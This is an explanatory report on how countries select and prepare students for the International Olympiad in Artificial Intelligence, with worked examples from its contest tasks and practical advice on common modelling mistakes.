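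Whichever method the organiser picks, it should name reserves. Hungary does this for the IAIO, another international AI olympiad. Under Magyar MI Diákolimpia's *Versenyszabályzat* (2026), a winter camp determines the team of four, two reserves and the reserves' order, so the reserves know who would be called first if a team member fell ill.

A highly reliable test can still be a poor one. A 300-question quiz, for example, might rank students in nearly the same order every time but select the wrong ones for a model-building contest.

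### Reports, interviews and coaches' opinions

Russia's criteria let coaches award up to 100 of a possible 800 points. Students can earn up to 600 points at the camp and up to 100 for results in earlier olympiads. Central University tells coaches to consider teamwork, English, initiative, communication and independence as well as the work itself. If two students have the same total, the one with the better camp score ranks higher.

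The coaches' assessment is an eighth of the total, which can decide who is selected because candidates near the cutoff may be only a few points apart. A coach who prefers one student's manner to another's can overturn a 20-point deficit. Teamwork is also an odd thing to reward when students win medals individually, although it matters in the Team Challenge and during a week abroad. The same coaches settle disputes about how to read the criteria, so a student who thinks the coaches misread them has to complain to those coaches.

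Japan asks students who do well in its data competition for written reports on their solutions, then interviews each of them for 30 minutes. Eight go on to the Asia Pacific Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, which in 2026 had four problems and lasted six hours. Four of the eight then represent Japan at the IOAI. After a ten-day contest at home, the reports and interviews are close to essential because they show whether students understand the work they submitted. The regional olympiad then tests students again, on tasks that the national selectors did not choose.

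However, interviewing a hundred candidates for half an hour each would take 50 hours, not counting the time to compare notes. Interviews also favour confident speakers, and interviewers may recognise a student's school or teacher. Having two interviewers ask everyone the same questions and mark separately would reduce these biases. But I think most countries would do better to use interviews only to confirm who did the work, and to rank students by their scores.

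### Students who never apply

An organiser has records only of the students who registered. To find out who is missing, it has to look at what the rules require of students before the test starts.

Taiwan's selection is free to enter but demands a lot of students. The written test is entirely in English, and students must travel to one university in Taoyuan to take it. They must also keep 19 days free, made up of seven in June, five in July and the week of the IOAI. Under the rules, anyone with a clash should not register. National Central University justifies the English requirement by saying that the camp and the international contest are in English. But the IOAI lets team leaders check and correct translations of the tasks for contestants who need them, so a student with weak English could do better at the IOAI in Astana than in Taiwan's selection test. Portugal offers its national tests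 in both Portuguese and English.

Nationality rules can also exclude students. Taiwan admits only its own nationals, and Singapore lets foreign students into its national contest but not onto the team. Both restrictions seem to conflict with the IOAI's rule that selection must be open to all residents who are in education in the country, unless the IOAI has agreed to exceptions. The IOAI's regulations also require national contests to be non-discriminatory and "inclusive within the age range" of the olympiad.

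Distance is the easiest barrier to lower. The Philippines used online platforms so that students from all 17 regions could join its first selection, according to Good News Pilipinas' *Philippines Opens Search for First National Team to World AI Olympiad*. Portugal held three phases online between February and April and asked only its finalists to come to Lisbon in May, as ONIA's *National Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* explains. An online round saves students the train fare, but they need a computer and a decent internet connection. Schools that agree to take part can provide both in their computer rooms.

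Requiring students to apply as a team is another, less visible barrier. In QES's *The 2nd International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Hong Kong student who later won gold recalls having to put together a team of four to apply for the selection. This is easy enough at a school with a computer club, but a student who is the only one interested in AI at a village school has no one to team up with.

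Singapore gives no extra time to students with learning difficulties. AI Singapore says this is because the contest exists to identify top performers for international competition. The contest allows 36 seconds per question, so the policy may exclude a student who reads slowly but would do very well in a six-hour practical round.

None of the organisers discussed here gives the number of girls who entered, so attempts to attract more are hard to judge. Hong Kong's informatics olympiad runs a separate girls' contest with up to six nominations per school, which gives schools a reason to look for girls who would not otherwise have entered. Taiwan reserves at least four of its 16 camp places for female candidates. If fewer than four register, the number of reserved places falls to match, so all of them go to the camp whatever their scores. The quota does not apply to the final team, which could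 still be all boys.

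## Preparing the students for the international contest

A student can do well in a national selection and still have large gaps in their knowledge of what the IOAI may test. The 2026 syllabus has 60 entries, and any topic not on it is officially out of scope (IOAI, 2025). Each entry has a label. "Theory" means contestants should understand how and why a method works, with breadth more important than depth. "Practice" means they should know when to use a method, be able to run it in code and understand the output.

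| Area | Entries | Practice only | Theory and practice | Theory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Classical machine learning and data science | 18 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Neural networks and deep learning | 18 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Computer vision | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Language and audio | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 35 | 24 | 1 |

Of the 60 entries, 59 call for practical skill and only 25 call for theory. IOAI gives the example of Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Contestants must be able to decide when and how to use it, but they do not need to fully understand how it works.

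Underfitting and overfitting is the only entry marked as theory alone. The label is odd, since a contestant who can define overfitting but cannot spot it in their own model will lose points. The remedies, however, such as testing a model on several different splits of the data, appear under practice.

### What the syllabus covers

The programming entries cover Python and its main libraries, including PyTorch, which most people use to build neural networks. Students also need to know how to train a model on a graphics processor.

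Classical machine learning covers methods that are mostly older than today's neural networks and still work well on tables of data. Decision trees, for example, sort cases with a chain of yes-or-no questions, and k-means clustering groups similar cases without labels. Students need to know the theory behind most of these methods.

A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units, with each layer passing numbers to the next. The theory here goes as far as the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, but students need to know it only for text and images.

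The only theory contestants need for computer vision is that of convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image to detect patterns such as edges. The other vision topics, from outlining objects in a photograph to generating new images, are practical. For language, contestants should understand how a model predicts the next word and how a pre-trained model turns text into numbers, but they only need to be able to use models for translation and speech recognition.

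Mathematics has no section of its own, but students cannot follow the theory without it. Take gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trained the snow leopard model. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)², so the best value is 3. The slope of the error is 2(w − 3), or −6 when w = 0. With a learning rate (the size of the steps) of 0.1, the next value is:

w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

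Each later step closes another fifth of the remaining gap. With a learning rate of 1.1, w jumps to 6.6, then to −1.32, and the error grows with each step. A student can find a learning rate that works without calculus by trying smaller values, but one who knows calculus will recognise the growing swings at once and save an hour. Other entries need linear algebra and probability in the same way.

### Kazakhstan's preparation and EUROAI

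CPFED had about four months to prepare the students between the national final and the IOAI. The *Vremya* article credits the medals to the students' own work and to months of preparation with coaches, training camps and international contests, but no report gives the dates of the camps, the coaches' names or what they taught.

July is better documented, because IOAI gave national organisers its own schedule on 30 June:

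| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | At-home tasks open |
| 10 July | Teams start preparing for the Team Challenge |
| 14–19 July | EUROAI, with four Kazakh students |
| 15 July | At-home round closes |
| 22 July | IOAI reviews the at-home results with national organisers |
| 2 August | Teams arrive in Astana |
| 4 August | First scored round |

EUROAI began four days after teams could start work on the robots and one day before the at-home round closed.

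EUROAI was a well-chosen rehearsal for the IOAI. In both contests, students compete individually and the main competition lasts two days. EUROAI's tasks cover machine learning, deep learning, language processing and computer vision, which make up most of the IOAI syllabus. Abu Kanabek won gold, Islamnur Khusainov and Dauzhan Beketov won silver, and Sultanbi Isatai won bronze. Korzhumbayev calls the results an important test before Astana, but he quotes no coach who says EUROAI was planned as one.

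The reports don't explain why these students were chosen for EUROAI. All of them except Khusainov already had a medal from Beijing. The other three newcomers on the team, Alem Amenov, Ulugbek Usmanov and Dinmukhammed Yntykbay, did not compete at EUROAI, although they had the most to gain from the practice. Perhaps EUROAI allowed only four students per country, or CPFED sent those it had already chosen.

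EUROAI was also a poor guide to who would do best. Kanabek finished ahead of Beketov there, but less than three weeks later Beketov came second among all contestants in Astana, according to Казахстанская правда's *Победителей международной олимпиады по ИИ наградили в Астане* (2026). Luck plays a large part in a single contest, so coaches can learn more from reviewing the students' mistakes than from the order of the medals. They had 16 days to do this between the end of EUROAI and the first scored round.

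### Preparation in Russia and Belarus

Russia and Belarus have published slightly more about their training.

| | Kazakhstan | Russia | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Reported training | Camps, no dates given | Two months with universities | Two blocks of classes, two weeks each |
| Reported timed practice | EUROAI, for four students | Mock rounds of three to five hours | None |
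| Medals in Astana | 2 gold, 2 silver, 4 bronze | 7 gold, 1 bronze | 1 silver, 1 bronze |

Nikita Pudovkin, one of the Russian gold medallists, said that leading universities had trained the team for two months. *Российские школьники поделились впечатлениями от победы на олимпиаде по ИИ* (Ананьева, 2026) quotes him as saying that the team solved timed contests to simulate IOAI conditions and adjusted to changes in the olympiad over the past year. *Российские школьники раскрыли секрет победы на олимпиаде по ИИ третий год подряд* (Life.ru, 2026) reports that another team member described a six-week programme with a structured method. The two accounts are consistent if the programme was the main part of the two months.

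This training was in addition to a long selection process. Russia had named its team by 12 May, after a camp with more than 30 hours of competition, so by then its students had had more contest practice than many teams get all year.

Belarus entered the IOAI for the first time in 2026. Its four students trained for several months at the National Children's Technopark, a state centre for young scientists, with teachers from Belarusian State University, according to ОНТ's *Участники из Беларуси впервые участвуют в Международной олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). Timur Sivko, who won the silver medal, describes a shorter schedule in BelTA's *Medals in AI. How Belarus prepares winners of international Olympiads* (2026), with two weeks of classes, two weeks of rest and two more weeks of classes. The several months may include lighter training outside these classes.

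Four weeks is short for this syllabus. Assuming the classes ran for six hours a day, six days a week, the students had 144 hours, or 2.4 hours for each of the 60 entries, which is too little to learn a topic like transformers from scratch. A camp of this length can fill gaps and give students practice, but they must arrive knowing most of the basics. The Belarusian team leader, Aleksei Tolstikov, attributed the result to a solid foundation in mathematics, good practical programming and competitive spirit, most of which the students must have developed at school.

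Russia's gold medals in the table may not be due only to its two months of training with universities, because Russia also chose from a much larger country, had entered before and tested its candidates for longer. Without scores from the start of each team's training, nobody can tell how much the students learned from their coaches and how much they already knew.

IOAI runs no paid bootcamps or training camps outside its official programme, and attending one run by anyone else does not affect whether a student or team can be selected or take part.

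### The at-home tasks

The at-home round, the part of the preparation that every team shares, had three tasks in 2026. The Times of Central Asia reports that students had a month for it, while IOAI's schedule runs from 1 to 15 July. Both can be right, because students had about two weeks to submit work for scoring, then almost three more to keep improving it before the first scored round, which developed the same themes.

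The round was also a trial of the contest itself, before any medals were at stake. Teams had until 17 July to raise problems with the translations, the submission platform and the results.

One task was to train a model that guides a delivery robot to a package and then to the right destination while avoiding obstacles. The newspaper does not describe the data or the scoring, but the task resembles problems that researchers often solve with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning is not in the 2026 syllabus, although IOAI's slides for the June briefing list it as a possible preparation topic.

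Students can stay within the syllabus by treating each move as a classification problem. An ordinary search algorithm finds the shortest route on each of thousands of invented maps. The student then trains a model to predict the algorithm's next move (up, down, left or right) from the map.

The robot may need to go left from a certain square on the way to the package, and right from the same square on the way to the destination. The model's input therefore has to include whether the robot is already carrying the package, because no amount of training can make up for that missing information.

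Small errors also add up. If a delivery takes 40 moves and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes 45% of deliveries without a mistake (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). At 99.5% per move, the figure rises to 82%. The robot can still complete a delivery after a wrong move if it finds its way back, but a model trained only on perfect routes has no training examples from the squares where a lost robot ends up. Starting some training routes from random squares fixes much of this problem.

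Another task was an AI version of Twenty Questions, in which contestants had to identify a hidden animal. None of the reports describes the third task, but it probably shared a theme with one of the problems on 4 August, since the first scored round built on the at-home work.

### Twenty Questions in numbers

The hidden animal was one of about 1,400, and contestants could ask at most 15 yes-or-no questions.

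A perfect question splits the remaining animals in half. After one such question 700 are left, then 350, then 175, and so on. Ten questions can separate at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 animals, which is too few, and 11 can separate 2,048. In the language of information theory, where one bit is the information in the answer to a perfect yes-or-no question, picking out one animal takes:

log₂(1,400) ≈ 10.5 bits

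So 11 perfect questions are enough, and the contestant has four to spare.

Real questions are rarely perfect. Suppose 420 of the 1,400 animals are mammals and the program asks, "Is it a mammal?" A "yes" cuts the list to 30% of its size and is worth log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.74 bits. A "no" leaves 70% of the list and is worth only 0.51 bits. But "no" is the more common answer, so the average is:

0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 ≈ 0.88 bits

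At that rate the program needs 10.5 / 0.88 ≈ 12 questions. If it asks about something rarer, such as whether the animal is one of 140 birds of prey, the split is 90/10 and the average drops to 0.47 bits. It would then need about 22 questions, seven more than the rules allow.

| Split | Average bits per question | Questions needed on average | Animals found within 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 11 | All |
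| 70/30 | 0.88 | About 12 | About 87% |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | About 22 | About 18% |

The last column assumes that every question makes the same split and ignores rounding when only a few animals are left. Even with an average of 12, about one in eight animals would still not be the only candidate after 15 questions, because an animal that keeps falling into the larger group gets a string of uninformative answers. With 90/10 questions, one or two lucky "yes" answers are not enough, and most games fail.

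A good program therefore asks whichever question splits the remaining animals most evenly. It cannot use a fixed order, because a question like "Does it have feathers?" is decent at the start but useless once earlier answers have shown that the animal is a bird.

All of this assumes that the answers are true. The newspaper does not report who or what answered the questions, but if a language model did, some of its answers would probably be wrong. Even a careful person could be unsure whether a frog lives in water. If a program deletes every animal that doesn't fit the latest answer, one wrong answer will permanently delete the right animal. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 11 are right is only 57%.

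The four spare questions help, but allowing for even one wrong answer uses all of them. To be certain of finding the animal when any one of the 15 answers may be wrong, the program must allow for 16 patterns of answers per animal: one with every answer true and 15 with a single false answer. That makes 1,400 × 16 = 22,400 patterns, which fit within the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 that 15 yes-or-no answers can form. Fourteen questions would be too few, because there would be 21,000 patterns to tell apart and only 16,384 available. Allowing for two errors in 15 answers would require 169,400 patterns, far more than the 32,768 available.

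This assumes perfect questions. Questions that split the field 70/30 yield about 13.2 bits in 15 answers, but allowing for one error requires log₂(22,400) ≈ 14.5 bits. A program can work with imperfect questions or a wrong answer, but may fail with both.

At a 5% error rate, 15 answers contain no more than one error 83% of the time. At 10%, this falls to 55%. The best defence is to give each animal a probability instead of deleting animals. With a 5% error rate, an animal that fits an answer gains by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 over one that does not. A wrong answer that counts against the frog puts it behind by a factor of 19, but it catches up with a rival as soon as one later answer fits the frog and not the rival.

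### How preparation goes wrong

A student could learn that whole calculation and still do badly on a similar task. One of the scored problems in 2025 gave contestants a list of hints and had them choose up to ten to lead a language model to a target word, according to an IOAI solution repository's *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025). Both games involve narrowing down a list, but in the 2025 problem the contestant picks the clues and a model guesses, while in the other game the contestant's program does the guessing. A student who had memorised the 2025 solution would have had to rewrite most of it for the other game.

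IOAI's *Call For Tasks* for the 2027 olympiad asks for problems with "hammer resistance", meaning they should not be easy to solve with standard general-purpose methods or brute force. Good tasks should also need several insights and reward partial solutions. Kirill Labzin, a Russian gold medallist, similarly said that the 2026 problems needed new ideas and non-standard methods.

Old tasks are still the best material for practice. IOAI's *AI Model Track* (2026) told AI developers, whose systems were to attempt the same problems as the students, to expect problems similar in nature to those of 2025. A coach can make students rethink an old task by removing half the labels, switching the metric from accuracy to F1 or banning the model that everyone used last time.

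Students also need practice under time limits. An IOAI round has three problems in six hours, or two hours per problem if the contestant divides the time equally. At home, a student can spend an entire weekend raising a score from 80 to 82 without harm, but in the contest, pursuing such a small gain may leave no time for another problem. The Russian team's mock rounds trained students to decide when to move on, but the student who described them mentioned rounds of three, four and perhaps five hours. At least one full six-hour round would be sensible, because tired people make different mistakes in the last hour.

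Preparation also includes learning to manage nerves. Yevgeny Shkumat, who won Belarus's bronze medal, said this was probably the hardest part of his first international contest. Pudovkin almost gave up hope of a gold medal during the first round, then saw from the results that everyone had found it hard, and he did well on the second day. Students who have always come near the top at home may never have faced a problem set so hard that even a good score looks low, and a coach can easily give them one in June.

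Untested code can also waste a contestant's time. Under the *Call For Tasks*, a task should run in less than ten minutes on a T4, a fairly modest graphics processor. If every run took the full ten minutes, a contestant could make 36 consecutive runs in six hours, or 12 per problem. A program that crashes while saving its answers at the end wastes one of those runs. Running it first on 1% of the data would reveal the same bug in a few seconds.

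Errors that don't cause a crash are worse. Suppose a student has a perfect model for the 200 test photographs from the reserve, 20 of which show a snow leopard, but the program shuffles the photographs before predicting and saves the answers as if they were in the original order. On average, only two of the 20 "leopard" answers will be matched to photographs of leopards. F1 falls from 1 to about 0.1, although accuracy is still 82%, and the student may spend the next two hours trying to improve a model that already works. Checking ten photographs with known labels would probably catch this.

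Students who rely on outside help while preparing may also have to work without it at the contest. One Russian team member used AI to clear up particular questions as he prepared, and said that he rarely encountered errors in its answers and caught them himself. That is a reasonable way to study, but the 2025 contest rules banned outside language-model services unless a task allowed them. IOAI also blocked GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers share code and solutions, partly to stop contestants from bringing in code from the at-home round. It left out libraries that automatically tune a model's settings.

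A student whose best work depends on any of these can therefore do much worse at the contest than their practice scores suggest. Coaches can check for this by having students rebuild one of their at-home solutions from memory, starting from an empty notebook and using only the permitted libraries and websites.

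## Solving the contest tasks in Astana

The medals in Astana depended on the two six-hour rounds of the Individual Contest. Both ran from 09:00 to 15:00, on 4 and 6 August, according to IOAI's *Schedule*, and each had three problems. Kirill Labzin, one of the Russian gold medallists, told Ананьева after the contest that the second round had seemed slightly harder to him.

Contestants wrote Python, mostly in Jupyter notebooks, according to The Times of Central Asia. A notebook holds code in short blocks and shows each block's output beneath it. A student can rerun one block without repeating the rest, which helps when loading the data takes several minutes. But values stay in memory after the student deletes the code that produced them, so a notebook can work for the student and then crash when a judging server runs it from the top. Restarting the notebook and running every block in order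 before submitting exposes this bug.

### Practice, translation and quarantine

All contestants had to attend a practice round on 3 August, from 07:30 to 09:30. In 2025, the practice session lasted an hour and a half and let students try the hall and the contest system without being scored. Students could also ask then for permission to bring a keyboard, a mouse or a medical device such as a glucose meter.

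On the contest days, team leaders started at 06:00 and had three hours to translate the three problems from English, eating breakfast while they worked. Contestants were due in the hall between 08:00 and 08:30, so they should have been inside before the leaders came out at 09:00.

Much of the security depends on that timing. Under IOAI's 2025 rules, leaders signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not use phones during the translation session. They could have their phones back afterwards, but could not discuss the tasks with anyone until the round ended. The rules for leaders were so strict because contestants were not quarantined before the round and could use their own devices, so a message leaked at 07:00 could have reached a student at breakfast.

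The leaders had a translation website. For languages it did not support, they edited a draft by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Leaders whose students read the same language could work together. Kazakhstan's leaders could have shared a Russian translation with several other countries, but would probably have had to produce a Kazakh one themselves. The rules banned adding hints to the translations. Every student received all the translations on paper and the English original on screen. IOAI published the translations after the contest so that other teams could check them.

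Even a faithful translation can mislead students, because Russian speakers often use the same word, *точность*, for both accuracy and precision. The trained snow leopard model had 95% accuracy and 75% precision. A student who improves the wrong metric may lose points on a task they otherwise understood. Students can avoid this by quickly checking the metric's name in the English text.

The contest hours were also easier for Kazakhstan's students, who had no jet lag, than for some other teams. The first round started at 01:00 São Paulo time, and the Brazilian students had officially been due to arrive only two days earlier.

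### Computers, software and permitted help

For the equipment and software, only the 2025 rules are available, and some details may have changed for Astana.

In 2025 the organisers gave each contestant a laptop and the same access to a graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory. That memory limits the size of the model a contestant can train. Running a model with a billion parameters takes about 2 GB if the computer stores each parameter in two bytes. Training all of it with Adam in 32-bit arithmetic takes about 16 GB, because the computer keeps four numbers for every parameter, at four bytes each: the parameter itself, its latest correction and two running averages. The intermediate results for each batch also need memory, so a billion parameters is close to the most a contestant could train in full.

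The installed libraries included PyTorch and scikit-learn, but not TensorFlow or Keras, which many beginners' courses use. IOAI said it had avoided libraries that automate much of the process of building a neural network. It did not apply this rule very strictly, since the final list included PyTorch Lightning, which handles part of the training code.

Students could not change the Python environment during the round. The 2025 IOAI task repository has instructions for recreating the same setup at home, with Python 3.12.7 and the exact package versions from the competition. Installing it is worth an hour of a coach's time, since a function's name may differ between versions of a library.

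Contestants could open the official sites for Python, PyTorch, scikit-learn and NumPy, the Python package index, a translation site, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and documentation. They could not log in or post questions. IOAI turned down a request to add arXiv, where researchers post papers, partly because six hours leaves too little time to read them properly.

Students could access Hugging Face but could not download models from it. The rules limited them to the pre-trained models available in the contest environment, such as ResNet, a network for recognising images.

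Students could use one chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model included in the contest platform. Each query was limited to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 3,000 English words, which is enough to ask about an error message or get help with a short function. The rules banned all other chatbots and coding assistants, and the organisers monitored and recorded the students' screens. It is unclear whether students in Astana had a similar assistant, although IOAI's June briefing on the technical rules covered language models.

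Students could also send questions to the Scientific Committee, but it answered with "yes", "no" or a reference to the documentation. The committee would ask a student to rephrase "How does the scoring treat repeated hints?" but could answer "May I use the same hint twice?" It sent any substantial answer to all contestants. It could also grant extra time for a frozen computer or a lost connection if the student reported the problem immediately.

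The 2025 rules give no maximum number of submissions. For the AI Models Track in 2026, IOAI allowed 50 per problem in an environment it called "analogous" to the students', so the students' limit may have been similar. A student would have had to submit every 2.4 minutes to use 50 attempts on each of three problems, so most would have run out of time or ideas long before reaching that limit.

### The six problems of 2026

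News reports do not name any of the six problems. IOAI's call for tasks links to a collection of tasks from 2024 to 2026, which is the first place for future teams to look.

The first round, on 4 August, built on the at-home tasks, so students probably worked on versions of the delivery robot and Twenty Questions. The new versions might have had larger maps, or answers that were sometimes wrong, but this is a guess. Even less is known about the second round, whose three problems were new.

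Older problems were varied. According to *awesome ioai tasks*, a community collection, one problem in 2024 gave contestants a model they could not change and asked them to produce the best features (the numbers that go into the model). Another had them adapt a language model to enciphered text in an unknown language, and a third had them get an image generator to produce a zebra.

The 2025 problems are the best documented. IOAI's *Educational Resources* links to the statements, the datasets and example solutions. The problem "Concepts" also has an unofficial solution that gives the points for each improvement, so it is a good one to follow from start to finish.

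### A 2025 problem from start to finish

In "Concepts", the third problem in the first round in Beijing, hints lead a language model to a target word from a list. The available hints included "Box", "Weapon", "Society" and "Fire". Contestants had to submit a notebook that produced four sequences of hints. The language model, called the guesser, ran on the judging server and returned its ten best guesses. The points below come from An IOAI solution repository, while the practice games and the small numerical example are additions to show the method.

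The first step is to read the metric. The score depended on how confidently the guesser found the target, so a hint that a person would find clever was useless if the guesser didn't connect it to the target. A hint also had to separate the target from the other words. If the target is "volcano" and the list also contains "candle", "Fire" fits both and may even lead the guesser to "candle".

The next step is to run the baseline unchanged. Here the baseline used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, to write the hints. Running it takes a few minutes and confirms that the notebook works and the answers have the right format. If a student's first submission is their own 200-line program and it fails, the fault could be in the program, the notebook or the answer format.

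Before improving the program, the student needs a way to test ideas without relying on the judging server. One option is to set up practice games with 60 target words, using 40 to develop the program and saving the other 20 until a version is worth checking. A second language model can play the guesser.

The stand-in has to be a different model from the one that picks the hints. If one model does both jobs, the hints will fit its own peculiar associations, and it will guess the target nearly every time. The real guesser doesn't share those associations, so the high practice score would be a poor measure of how well the hints work for the real guesser.

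Twenty games is also a small sample. If the program succeeds in 70% of games in the long run, luck typically moves the result by about two games either way. A rise from 14 successes to 15 could therefore easily be luck, but a rise from six to 14 is evidence of progress.

The obvious place to look for the main error is the prompt, the instruction given to the language model. A more descriptive prompt, together with a newer model of about half a billion parameters, raised the score to about 16–18 points. According to the repository, this approach came from Australia and Brazil. Because the prompt and the model changed together, it is impossible to tell from the score alone which one helped.

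The task allowed only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and according to the repository even the best of these are very bad at this game. Reading ten of the model's outputs would probably make that clear. Many students would keep rewriting the prompt at this point because it had just earned them 16 points, but no wording could fix the main error, which was asking such a small model to choose the hints at all.

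The Greek solution changed that one thing. Instead of asking the model for hints, it used a model to turn every hint and every word on the list into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents meaning. Words with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program measured this with cosine similarity:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

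Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show how this works. Suppose they stand for heat, height and the sea, with "volcano" as (3, 4, 0), "candle" as (1, 0, 0) and "lighthouse" as (0, 3, 4). The hint "Fire" is (1, 0, 0). Its similarity to "volcano" is 3 / (1 × 5) = 0.6, because the length of (3, 4, 0) is 5. With "Mountain" as (0, 1, 0) and "Sea" as (0, 0, 1), the full set is:

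| Hint | Volcano (target) | Candle | Lighthouse | Use the hint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No, closest to "candle" |
| Mountain | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Sea | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | No, closest to "lighthouse" |

The program kept a hint only if the target was the closest word to it. This rule scored 67 points, about 50 more than the improved prompt. It needed no training, so a student could test a new version in seconds.

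The rule still discards some good hints. "Fire" alone points to "candle", but "Fire" and "Mountain" together describe a volcano better than either does alone. Adding their vectors gives (1, 1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.99 to "volcano", 0.71 to "candle" and 0.42 to "lighthouse". The target leads its nearest rival by 0.28 with both hints, compared with 0.20 with "Mountain" alone. A natural next step is therefore to choose the hints as a set, each time adding the one that most increases the target's lead.

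| Version of the solution | Team credited | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt and a larger language model | Australia, Brazil | About 16–18 |
| Hints chosen by comparing vectors | Greece | 67 |
| Best listed solution, method not described | Singapore | 92 |

Singapore may have chosen hints as a set or done something quite different.

After each submission, the student should compare the official score with the practice score. If both rise, the change was probably good, and the student should save a copy before trying anything else. If the practice score rises and the official one falls, the stand-in may be a poor match for the real guesser. Luck also matters, because only four sequences are scored. If they count equally, each is worth up to 25 points, so one lucky or unlucky game can hide the effect of a change.

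### Failures and their signs

The gap between a student's own test score and the visible score on the contest platform can reveal several kinds of failure. The scores in this table are invented:

| Student's own test | Visible score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 84 | No sign of a problem |
| 82 | 91 | Tuning to the visible score |
| 96 | 81 | Leakage in the student's own test |
| 83 | 10 | A bug in the submission, such as answers in the wrong order |

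A gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove what caused it. The organisers' data may be harder, for example if their photographs were taken in winter and the student's in summer.

Tuning to the visible score is tempting because gains from luck look like progress. In the earlier example, luck alone raised the best score among 20 equally good models from 90% to about 95%. With 50 models, the best would typically show 96%. Most of the inflation therefore comes from the first 20 attempts, so a lower limit on submissions would not help much unless it were very low. Contestants would be better protected if they decided before submitting how large a gain would count as an improvement, and ignored smaller changes.

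Leakage happens when information about the test answers gets into the training data. Suppose the cameras in the nature reserve take three almost identical photographs each time something moves. If a student holds back a random 20% of the photographs, about 96% of those held back will have at least one near-copy in the training data (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). The model can then match the rock and the shadow instead of recognising the leopard, and its answer will still count as correct on the student's own test. Holding back all three photographs from an event together solves this, but the student has to notice that they come in threes, most easily by looking through the data for five minutes before writing any code.

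A model can also be accurate but too slow. Suppose the program must process 20,000 images in ten minutes. A trial with 200 images takes nine seconds, and one with 400 takes 14 seconds. The extra 200 images therefore took five seconds, and the other four went on loading the model. The full run should take:

4 + (20,000 / 200) × 5 = 504 seconds, or 8.4 minutes

That is within the time limit, but if the judging server is half as fast, the run will take almost 17 minutes and score nothing. A popular trick is to average the predictions for five slightly altered copies of each image, which can improve accuracy a little, but here it would take 42 minutes even on the faster machine. A student can rule it out with two short trials before spending half an hour writing the code.

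Training can also run past the end of the round. The 2025 rules allowed no extra time for it, so a model that still needed five minutes at 15:00 could not be used. The organisers gave warnings 15, five and one minute before the end. If a run takes ten minutes, a contestant has time for only one more after the first warning, and cannot repeat it if it fails.

The mistake that loses the most points is probably spending all six hours on one problem. A student who scored 92 on "Concepts" and never opened the other two problems would have finished the day with 92 points, while one who stopped at 67 and earned 20 on each of the others would have had 107. The last 25 points on "Concepts" were worth pursuing only if the student could not have earned 25 elsewhere in the same time, and the first points on an untouched problem are usually the easiest.

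The scoreboard in 2025 gave students some help in deciding whether to keep working on a problem or move on. For each problem, it showed the baseline's score and the best raw score any other contestant had achieved so far, but not anyone's rank. If a student has an F1 of 0.71 and the best is 0.73, more tuning will probably gain little and it is time to move on. If the best is 0.93, another contestant has had an idea that the student has missed. The comparison is less useful in the first two hours, when the strongest contestants may still be working on other problems.

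A sensible plan would be to read all three problems and submit all three baselines in the first 40 minutes, which leaves just over an hour and a half for each problem and half an hour at the end to rerun the final versions. Few students will follow this plan exactly, and they shouldn't if one problem is going very well. But writing it down gives them a set time to check whether they are stuck.

### The Team Challenge

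The Team Challenge began on 3 August, the day before the first medal round. From 14:00 to 19:00, all teams tested their code in a simulation, a computer model of a robot and its surroundings. The organisers planned to announce the ten best teams the next day, between 17:00 and 19:00. Those teams then worked with real robots at Alem.ai, an AI centre in Astana, and competed in a live final there on 7 August, from 09:00 to 12:00.

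The robots came from Galbot, a Chinese robotics company that sponsored the challenge. News reports say that the finalists adapted and debugged their programs, but not what the robots had to do. Astana Hub mentions building and programming robots, and presenting to an international jury.

The timetable was hard on the finalists. IOAI set aside 4–6 August for robot practice, but the medal rounds took six hours on both 4 and 6 August, and the announcement came late on 4 August. A student who spent 5 August debugging a robot went into the second medal round with less rest than a rival whose team had been eliminated. I would have put the robot practice after that round, even if that added a day, though there is no evidence that the schedule hurt any finalist's medal result.

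### Why working code can fail on a robot

A program can overfit to a simulation, much as a model can overfit to its training photographs. The simulated floor is perfectly flat, the camera points exactly where it should, and the same command always has the same effect. Programmers may not notice that their code depends on these conditions.

Suppose a robot has to drive five metres to a table and pick up a cup. Three small differences from the simulation would be enough to make it miss:

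| Difference | Size | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels slip on the real floor | 2% of the distance | 10 cm after five metres |
| Camera is slightly crooked | 2 degrees | 3.5 cm for a cup one metre away |
| Camera image arrives late | 0.2 seconds at 0.5 metres per second | 10 cm |

A gripper that opens a few centimetres wider than the cup cannot absorb errors of ten centimetres.

The usual remedy is feedback. The robot can drive most of the five metres, stop 20 cm short, take another picture and measure the remaining distance before closing the gripper. Slipping by 2% over the last 20 cm causes an error of only 4 mm. Stopping also removes the error from the late image, because the robot is still when it takes the picture. It doesn't remove the error from the crooked camera, which the team has to correct separately by measuring an object at a known position.

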